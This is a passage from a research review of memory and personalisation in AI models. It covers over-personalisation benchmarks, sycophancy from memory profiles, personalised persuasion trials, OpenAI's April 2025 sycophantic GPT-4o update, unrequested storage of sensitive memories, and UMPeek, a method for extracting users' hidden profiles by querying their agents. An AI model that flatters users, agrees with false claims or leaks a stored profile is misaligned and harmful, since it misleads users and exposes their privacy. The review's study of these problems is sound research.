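| Mem0 | 48.2 | 46.2 | 56.0 | 44.4 | 46.3 | 6.1 |
| MemU | 38.0 | 37.4 | 54.0 | 37.8 | 40.5 | 56.8 |
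| MemOS | 42.7 | 36.6 | 54.7 | 39.2 | 41.9 | 77.9 |

Adding memory lowered the average by 26 to 61 per cent across all six models. Hu and colleagues conclude that more sophisticated memory systems tend to over-personalise more. The GPT-4o-mini results clearly support this on irrelevance, but on false facts RAG did about as badly as the others. Good recall alone does not explain over-personalisation, since Mem0 had by far the worst recall and still over-personalised more than RAG.

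Two of the measures need careful reading. Models often accepted invented memories even without a memory system. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored only 26 on those questions without memory and 14 to 17 with it, so memory worsened an existing fault. The second measure, the repetition score, is one minus the average similarity between a model's answers to related questions. A vegetarian who asks for five recipes should get five without meat, but that similarity would lower the score.

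### Why irrelevant memories affect the answer

Memory systems tend to return something even when nothing relevant exists. In OP-Bench, they could retrieve up to five memories per question, and many of the memories they retrieved had little similarity to the question. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) notes that deployed assistants often insert what they remember as a flat list of facts and preferences. A user's diet and job then appear in the same form whatever the question is about.

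Hu and colleagues also measured attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token contributes when a model processes the next one. Per token, models gave retrieved memories more than twice as much attention as the user's question. This could explain why an irrelevant memory takes over an answer, which they call "memory hijacking". But attention is only indirect evidence of influence, because a model can attend to a passage without changing its answer.

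A stricter relevance filter would help with unrelated questions but not with baiting ones. The memories that MemU retrieved for baiting questions were, on average, about 80 per cent similar to the question. For example, a basketball player's history is close in subject to a question about somebody else's pulled muscle.

Hu and colleagues therefore tried five remedies that work after retrieval. Three have a model discard irrelevant memories or condense the useful ones into notes. With GPT-4o-mini, these raised OP-Bench scores by up to 20 per cent but often lowered LoCoMo scores, by as much as 8.5 per cent. The other two, one of which has the model criticise and rewrite its own draft, kept LoCoMo scores stable but raised OP-Bench scores by at most 6.7 per cent. Every combination still scored well below the model without memory on OP-Bench. The drop in LoCoMo scores is also only a proxy for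 lost usefulness, because LoCoMo tests whether an assistant remembers facts about a user, not whether the user finds the answer more helpful.

In *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026) have the model reason about what the user intends and then decide which memories to use. They report that this resolved 80 per cent of the bad cases they had observed in a large commercial assistant. A full assessment would also count any good answers that the method made worse.

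### Real conversations and memory profiles

OP-Bench uses invented questions and conversations. Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected real ones. For two weeks, 38 students at American colleges used a chatbot based on GPT 4.1 Mini for their ordinary queries. They averaged 90 queries each, and a typical record was about 34,000 tokens long.

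The researchers distinguish two kinds of sycophancy. Agreement sycophancy means being too affirming or flattering, and perspective sycophancy means reflecting the user's viewpoint too closely. To test for agreement sycophancy, they adapted ten posts from a Reddit forum about personal conflicts, in which readers had judged the poster to be at fault. A reply counted as sycophantic only if it gave no hint that the user had done anything wrong.

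Five models each answered without context, with a participant's conversations, and with a memory profile condensed from those conversations. The table shows the share of sycophantic replies without context and the estimated change, in percentage points, with each kind of context.

| Model | No context | User's conversations | Memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
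| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

For three models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the conversations it summarised. But the profile came with an instruction to personalise the reply, and Jain and colleagues suggest that this instruction may matter more than the information in the profile. Llama 4 Scout did not follow this pattern, perhaps because it wrote poor profiles. It also produced gibberish with some long contexts, so the researchers excluded 38 per cent of the user conversations from its results. The increase is not inevitable, as GPT 5.1 shows, but even without context that model failed to suggest any fault in 41 per cent of cases.

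In the test of perspective sycophancy, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini each described policies on American political topics such as immigration and taxes. Participants rated on a four-point scale how closely each description matched their own views, without knowing which description the model had written with their conversations as context. They also rated how well the model had guessed their politics.

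Context alone did not significantly change how closely the models' descriptions matched a participant's views, but the match was closer when the model had accurately inferred the participant's politics. Descriptions based on a very accurate inference scored about 0.4 points higher for Claude and 0.24 higher for GPT 4.1 Mini than those written with no inference. The accuracy of a model's inferences about a participant's personality did not predict agreement sycophancy. A model can therefore agree too readily with someone whose personality it has misjudged, but it needs a good estimate of their politics to reproduce their views.

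### Warmth and independence

A reply can sound more sympathetic without changing its verdict. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) measures affective alignment and epistemic independence separately. The first covers emotional validation and deferential hedging, and the second covers whether a model challenges the user's account of a problem and holds its position under pressure.

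Kelley and Riedl generated 500 personas from random combinations of traits, including age, sex, education and personality. Nine models answered the same questions with and without a randomly chosen persona, and received no instruction on how to use it. A judge model then compared the two answers. If the persona made no difference, answers with and without it should each win half the comparisons.

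In conflicts from the same Reddit forum, the answer with a persona was more validating in 64 per cent of comparisons and more hedged in 68 per cent, but it was no more likely to accept the user's framing or shift the blame. In personal advice, validation and hedging rose by similar amounts, but the answer with a persona accepted the user's framing more in only 27 per cent of comparisons. In debates, models with a persona were more open to the user's opinion in 70 per cent of comparisons.

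Kelley and Riedl explain the difference by the assistant's role, arguing that an adviser uses personal details to diagnose the problem while a peer uses them to preserve the relationship. The tasks also differ in subject and format, so the role is only one possible explanation. Challenging the user's framing is also not always an improvement. Telling someone that their dispute with a flatmate comes from their introversion could itself be over-personalisation, and because the persona was random, a diagnosis based on it gives no information about the person who originally wrote the question.

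In longer debates, one copy of Qwen3 235B defended a position for ten rounds while another attacked it. The defender did not abandon its position significantly more often when it was given a description of its opponent's persona, but it did when the opponent argued from personal experiences invented to fit that persona. In a separate test, such arguments made the defender more likely to favour a user's immediate preference over their long-term goal.

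**Evidence on stereotypes.** Kelley and Riedl also tested how much personal detail it took to change Qwen3 235B's tone. After a user disagreed with the model, adding neutral text made no difference to its openness. With only demographic facts about the user, its answer was the more open one in 84 per cent of comparisons. This is hard to reconcile with their claim in the abstract that demographic information alone does not drive the effects. Across the models, personas that seemed likely to want validation also received more open replies, although none had asked for validation.

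A person's age or job is no evidence about whether biofuel is sustainable, so demographic facts should not make a model more likely to accept that person's opinion on it. But these results compare some demographic information with none, so they don't test stereotyping directly. A direct test would change one fact, such as the user's sex, and check whether the recommendation changed. Jain and colleagues found no significant link between sycophancy and users' gender or politics, but their study had 38 participants, too few to rule one out.

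### Whether the profile has to be right

A profile may cause harm even when the assistant has guessed it badly. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, compare a matching profile with somebody else's. They count only inappropriate agreement, meaning failure to challenge a claim that needs correction.

The test set contains 3,298 messages, each written to tempt a model into agreeing with one of 953 synthetic people. Every message went to 14 models, including Claude 4.6 Opus, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each message came after a one-paragraph profile, a 32,000-token conversation, both or neither. The mismatched profile described someone as different as possible from the synthetic person in age, gender, occupation, politics and ethnicity. The table shows the average effect of each kind of text on its own.

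| Text before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Matching profile | +7.0 |
| Mismatched profile | +0.3 (not significant) |
| Matching person's conversation | +1.7 |
| Different person's conversation | +2.2 |
| Conversation about maths, science and coding | −1.5 |

The matching profile increased inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Its effect fell to 3.9 points when the long technical conversation came between the profile and the message. The researchers switched off the models' reasoning modes throughout, so the results may not apply to models that reason before they answer.

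The accurate profiles did harm and the mismatched ones had little effect, but either accuracy or relevance could explain the difference. The researchers wrote each message for a particular person, so that person's profile is more likely to relate to the message's subject. Suppose a nurse makes a false claim about vaccines. Her own profile mentions nursing, while the mismatched profile might describe a retired farmer. The farmer's profile is both wrong about her and unrelated to vaccines.

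Adding a wrong but relevant profile would separate the two explanations. Suppose the woman is an accountant and the assistant has wrongly recorded that she is a nurse. The assistant sees only the profile and her message, so it is as likely to agree with her as with a real nurse who sends the same words. Accuracy can therefore affect the answer only by changing how well the profile fits the message. Accurate profiles will probably fit more often, because people ask about their own lives, but a false profile that fits is as dangerous as an accurate one.

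Some of the harm can occur even without a relevant profile. A different person's conversation increased inappropriate agreement slightly more than the matching person's did. Jain and colleagues found that synthetic conversations with no personal content increased agreement sycophancy by 5 points for GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 15 for Llama 4 Scout. By contrast, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a small decrease after a technical conversation, so the effect of context without personal details seems to depend on the model and the material.

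Jain and colleagues' memory profiles described real participants, but the conflicts came from strangers on Reddit. The profiles were therefore no more relevant to the conflicts than Kelley and Riedl's random personas, which did not change judgements of blame. The instruction to personalise is one likely reason the results differed, though the two studies also used different models and measures.

Researchers could test this by keeping the profile fixed and varying the instruction. *PersistBench* (2026), a benchmark for when assistants should disregard long-term memories, includes two suitable prompts. The permissive prompt tells the model that a personalised response is always better than a generic one. The restrictive prompt tells it to ignore memories unless a correct answer strictly requires them.

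Perspective sycophancy is an exception, because an assistant can mirror a user's real views only if it has inferred them correctly. Better inference can therefore increase this kind of sycophancy. Excessive agreement, by contrast, can occur when the profile only seems to fit, and sometimes without a profile.

### When mirroring is what the user wants

Someone whose father has just died probably wants sympathy before practical advice. Jain and colleagues argue that removing all mirroring could destroy personalisation and empathy that users value. They suggest that reflecting a user's perspective may help in personal advice but not in political discussion. It is hard to tell welcome adaptation from a reply that only pleases the user.

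Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that much of people's preference for agreement concerned true claims, so counting agreement is not enough. In three datasets of people's choices between responses, they calculated how often the preferred response was more agreeable than the alternative, minus how often it was less agreeable. This gap was 10.6 points in HH-RLHF, where paid workers chose the more helpful response, and 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where users of a public website voted. It was only 1.5 in Community Alignment, which had annotators from five countries. For valid factual claims, the gap was about 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena.

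But for invalid claims about morality or relationships, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. So whether people reward unwarranted agreement seems to depend on who is choosing and what the researchers ask them to judge. A developer who treats every choice as evidence of what is good for the user would train quite different assistants on the three datasets.

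Automated judges can introduce the same problem when developers tell them to reward desirable qualities. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write a scoring guide for each of 20 qualities. The guide for social harmony rewarded avoiding contentious corrections even when the user was factually wrong. For each quality, they trained one copy of Llama 3.2 3B by reinforcement learning on a judge's scores using that guide, and another using a guide that rewarded the opposite quality. Models trained with the original guides agreed inappropriately in 39.9 per cent of cases, compared with 36.9 per cent for those trained with the opposite guides. The researchers had picked qualities likely to encourage sycophancy, and with 20 random ones the difference went in both directions. The experiment shows that a reasonable goal can lead to sycophancy if the scoring guide defines it as agreement, but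 not how often this happens in practice.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) gets more direct evidence of the personalisation users want. It shows users responses that draw on memory in different ways, collects their preferences, and uses these to train a reward model to learn whether and how a memory should affect a response. This method suits problems of irrelevance and repetition, because users are the best judges of whether they wanted another superhero or a reminder of their hobby.

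Users' preferences are less useful for detecting false agreement. The girl who campaigns for clean air might prefer the tutor's "yes" about electric cars because she doesn't know it is wrong. Detecting that error requires checking the claim independently, as in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' test, where annotations record whether each claim warrants agreement. In a dispute with a friend, there may be no fact to check. A reply that blames the user as much as before may still have a different effect if its tone is warmer. Kelley and Riedl caution that people may take consistent sympathy and hedging as agreement, even though a careful reader would find none in the text.

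## Studies of people and of deployed assistants

Comparing two replies can show that an assistant adapted to a user's profile, but not whether this changed the user's beliefs. Researchers measure that in randomised trials, where they assign people to a model that has information about them or to one that has none, and record their opinions before and after the conversation. Evidence about deployed products comes from company statements, data that users export and outside audits.

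### Trials of personalised persuasion

Early findings conflicted on whether tailoring one-way messages makes them more persuasive. In four studies with 1,788 participants in total, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024, *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*) found that messages ChatGPT had matched to people's psychological profiles influenced them more than generic messages did. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) report in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* that they found no gain from tailoring political messages to people's demographic attributes. They had tested one model and one way of prompting it, and they expected later experiments to find an advantage.

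*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known trial with live conversations. In 600 short debates, 900 participants argued against GPT-4 or another participant, each taking an assigned side of a question such as whether students should wear school uniforms. In half the debates, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. GPT-4 was instructed to use these facts to persuade. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

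The table shows how much each condition changed the odds of greater agreement with the opponent, compared with a human opponent who had no personal information.

| Opponent | Personal information | Change in odds | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Yes | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |
| GPT-4 | No | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| GPT-4 | Yes | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |

Only the last interval excludes zero, but its figure of 81 per cent is not an estimate of what personalisation adds, because that condition differs from the baseline in two ways. The opponent is a machine, and it also has the information. Comparing the last two rows gives the effect of the information alone, an increase in the odds of about 49 per cent. The original article called this difference statistically significant, but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) reported in September, in *Author Correction*,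 that this was a calculation error. The corrected interval runs from −2.9 to +127.6 per cent, and they now state that the comparison cannot establish on its own that personalisation helped GPT-4.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran much larger trials, later published in *Science*. Almost 77,000 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models, and rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. The researchers personalised the models in three ways:

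- They added the person's initial rating, and their written explanation of it, to the model's prompt.
- They fine-tuned models on conversations labelled with participants' attitudes, demographic details and political affiliations.
- They trained a reward model to use all this information when choosing the most persuasive of several candidate replies.

Together, these methods increased persuasion by an average of 0.43 percentage points, and no method added more than one point in any study. The table compares this with other changes the researchers tested.

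| Change to the model | Gain in persuasion (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Information about the person | 0.43 |
| Ten times as much computation in training | 1.59 |
| A prompt to supply facts and evidence, instead of a basic persuasive prompt | 2.29 |
| A reward model that picks the most persuasive reply (open-source models) | 2.32 |
| A later version of GPT-4o instead of an earlier one | 3.50 |

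These results are more compatible than they look. If people's ratings have a standard deviation of about 25 points, a shift of 0.43 points corresponds to a roughly 3 per cent rise in the odds of greater agreement. The corrected interval from the debates includes a rise that small. The trial had only 150 debates per row of the first table, too few to distinguish a trivial benefit from a large one.

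The benefit may also have been larger in the debates because GPT-4 could make few arguments. Salvi and colleagues limited it to one or two sentences at each of three stages. In the larger trials, conversations averaged seven turns, and one version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when prompted to give information. Suppose that only one of 40 possible arguments would change a particular person's mind, and that a profile narrows the candidates to ten. The profile would raise the chance of using the right argument from 7.5 to 30 per cent for a model that can make three arguments, but only from 92.5 to 100 per cent for one that can make 37.

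In a longer conversation, the model also learns more about the person. In both trials, the model in the "no personalisation" condition had no information in advance but could still respond to what the participant wrote. The trials therefore measure the effect of adding a ready-made profile, not the total effect of adapting to someone. The kind of information supplied is a less convincing explanation for the difference, since a person's own reasons for a view should be at least as useful as their age and education.

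A later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), found that AI persuaded people more effectively than champion debaters and professional canvassers did. It covered 18,978 conversations, but its main experiments never varied what the AI knew about the person, so it cannot isolate the effect of personalisation. It does support the idea that volume matters. AI changed attitudes by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. When the researchers restricted it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The researchers consider the possibility that a person who hears more claims is more likely to meet an argument they are receptive to. If so, making more claims partly substitutes for having a profile of the person.

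Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, the persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. An assistant that talks to the same user every day might renew it, but these experiments did not test that. In all these trials with live conversations, the model was instructed to persuade, so they measure whether persuasion works, not whether an assistant trained to please its users would attempt it.

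### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI had given no instruction to persuade anyone. By Sunday 27 April the company had decided the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

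The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It also believes that users' ratings probably amplified the problem, because they can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI describes a general change in behaviour, whereas the models that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated users' ratings learned to target particular users.

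OpenAI said it had seen cases in which an assistant's memory of a user made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that memory increased it broadly. Jain and colleagues later found that memory profiles increased sycophancy in some models and not in others.

The fault passed OpenAI's release tests mainly because none of them measured sycophancy specifically and the small group of users who tried the new version in advance seemed to like it. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that it had just added to the reward. If users rate flattery highly, that bias raises both the reward in training and the score in the trial, so a good score is weak evidence that training went well. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, which it later called the wrong decision.

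In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. It also promised users more control, including a choice of default personalities. In its second statement, OpenAI committed to testing for sycophancy before each release and to blocking a release over behavioural problems, even if users' ratings look good.

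The second commitment addresses the mistake more directly. Carroll and colleagues' analysis of longer horizons suggests that a focus on long-term satisfaction can still reward slower kinds of influence. For example, a user who has come to depend on an assistant's approval might report high satisfaction for months.

The incident shows that this kind of fault can reach a product that 500 million people were using each week. It is much weaker evidence about the cause, because OpenAI made several changes at once and calls its explanation an early assessment. To isolate the effect of the ratings, the company would have to train otherwise identical versions with and without them. Neither statement reports such a comparison, and outsiders cannot make one without the training data and the reward weights.

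### What assistants store about their users

Users in the European Union have a legal right to a copy of the data a company holds about them. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, analysed ChatGPT histories that 80 people had obtained under this right and donated. The histories contained 2,050 saved memories from 65 of the participants.

In Dash and colleagues' study, only 4 per cent of ChatGPT's memories followed a message in which the user asked it to remember, save or forget something. ChatGPT created the other 96 per cent without such a request, which OpenAI's policy allows for information that may be useful later. Dash and colleagues identified requests by searching for particular words, so they may have missed some. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), a study of health information in ChatGPT logs and memories, uses approximate matching to include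 misspelled and transliterated requests.

About half of the memories (52 per cent) contained psychological information, such as a user's fear of failing in a major career decision. Seven per cent, or roughly 140, contained data in the categories that European law protects most strictly, most often about health. This conflicts with OpenAI's stated policy that ChatGPT should not store sensitive information unless the user asks. The researchers detected 84 requests to store information, and even if all of them had concerned such data, more than 40 sensitive memories would remain without a request. These numbers are approximate because GPT-4o labelled the memories and agreed with human annotators only 74 per cent of the time on average.

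Dash and colleagues also found that 84 per cent of the memories were directly grounded in what the user had written. This figure measures whether the memories match the conversation, not whether they are true of the person. If a pupil politely praised a story lesson, a memory that the pupil likes such lessons would be grounded but might still be wrong. The exported data contain no true profile to check the memories against. Only the users could identify such errors, and the researchers had their messages but not their assessments of the memories.

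Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, asked people to judge what a model had concluded about them. They built a tool that reads a person's ChatGPT history, extracts facts and draws further inferences from those facts. In their example, a user asks for help with a sick-leave note and mentions that she can still send a client some work that night. The tool infers, with 78 per cent confidence, that she may feel pressure to work while ill. She never wrote that, so a list of stored facts might not contain it.

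Eighteen regular ChatGPT users judged 215 inferences that a research tool made from their own histories. They reacted with more curiosity than distress, although most were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Some of these inferences misrepresented the person. Others were right, but the person wanted them hidden or saw no reason for the system to have them. Participants were generally comfortable with the chatbot's provider using the inferences, and less comfortable with advertisers or other companies' apps doing so. Because the inferences came from the research tool, these judgements do not measure the accuracy of ChatGPT's own profile of each user. Eighteen volunteers are also too few to show how common each reaction is.

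### What users can inspect

ChatGPT lets users read, change and delete their saved memories, but the list may be incomplete. *FORGETMENOT* (2026), an audit of commercial assistants, compared the memories that each product displays with what it reveals when asked. In one test, ChatGPT's memory page displayed 40 per cent of the personal attributes, Replika's 39 per cent and Claude's 25 per cent. Gemini and Copilot displayed none. Questions about specific attributes revealed on average 21 per cent more than the visible memory did.

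*FORGETMENOT* treats the difference as information that the assistants hold but do not show. Some of it may come from old conversations that the assistant can search, and a model can also correctly infer an attribute from others it has. A user who deletes an entry from the list will not remove the fact if the assistant can recover it from an old conversation.

Correcting a profile, for example by fixing a wrong job title, also solves only part of the problem, because Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that even an accurate profile can increase inappropriate agreement. Someone who wants franker answers may do better to limit when the assistant uses the profile than to perfect its contents. Some of Monteiro and colleagues' participants wanted similar limits on accurate inferences, though their concern was who else could use the inferences.

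### Recovering a hidden profile from behaviour

If a profile affects what an assistant does, an observer can infer the profile from the assistant's choices. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents*, tested how much a stranger could learn this way. In their setup, an agent deals with other people or businesses on a user's behalf. The observer can send the agent ordinary requests but cannot see or ask about its memory.

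The UMPeek method starts from a choice that the request left open. Suppose a request for restaurants does not mention diet, and the agent recommends vegetarian places. UMPeek hypothesises that the user is vegetarian and repeats the request to see whether the pattern persists. It then changes the task, for example to arranging catering, again without mentioning diet. Another vegetarian choice supports the hypothesis, while a menu full of meat contradicts it. UMPeek reports a claim only if the agent's choices support it and none contradicts it.

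Li and colleagues scored the claims with F1, the combination of precision and recall that RLPA also uses. Across four benchmarks and three memory systems, UMPeek scored 0.619 using up to 16 follow-up requests, while the best of seven existing attacks scored 0.100. The choice of requests mattered more than their number. On a balanced subset of the tests, the adaptive sequence scored 0.651, while a fixed sequence of about the same length scored 0.281.

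The method also worked on commercial memory services from Google, Amazon and Mem0, although less well. With at most three requests, it scored an average of 0.500, against 0.180 for the best alternative. The tests used 20 invented user histories per service, and the scores measure success only on facts that the researchers had confirmed the service retained. The tests did not cover consumer chatbots such as ChatGPT. Defences that altered only the agent's replies left much of the information recoverable. Stronger controls reduced the leak but also made the agent less useful, as one would expect when the choices that help the user also reveal the profile.

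Hiding a user's profile therefore does not keep it private from the people their assistant deals with. The same reasoning can be used to check an assistant from outside. A pupil could request lessons on several topics without specifying a style, then repeat the requests from a new account. If only the old account's lessons contain stories, the assistant is probably using a stored preference or past conversations. If the lessons in both accounts contain them, it may tell stories to everyone.

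Such a check covers only information that changes a visible choice in the tasks the user tries. It also cannot distinguish between profiles that lead to the same lessons, such as "prefers stories" and "dislikes practical work".

### Training with real users over weeks

None of the following projects trained an assistant to discover hidden profiles through weeks of conversation with real people. CURIO and RLPA learned from simulated users, and PLUS learned from recorded choices. Jain and colleagues collected two weeks of real conversations but did not train the assistant on them. OpenAI trained GPT-4o partly on real users' ratings, but did not mention a reward for inferring profiles in either of its statements.

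A study that did so would need a control group, because preferences also change without an assistant. Suppose that the share of pupils who say they prefer stories rises from 50 to 70 per cent over six weeks with a tutor that learns their profiles. If it rises from 50 to 65 per cent among pupils whose tutor does not adapt, only five of the 20 points are due to the adaptation. Researchers would also need to record each pupil's preference before the first lesson. Otherwise, a tutor that had persuaded its pupils to like stories would appear to have inferred their existing preferences correctly.
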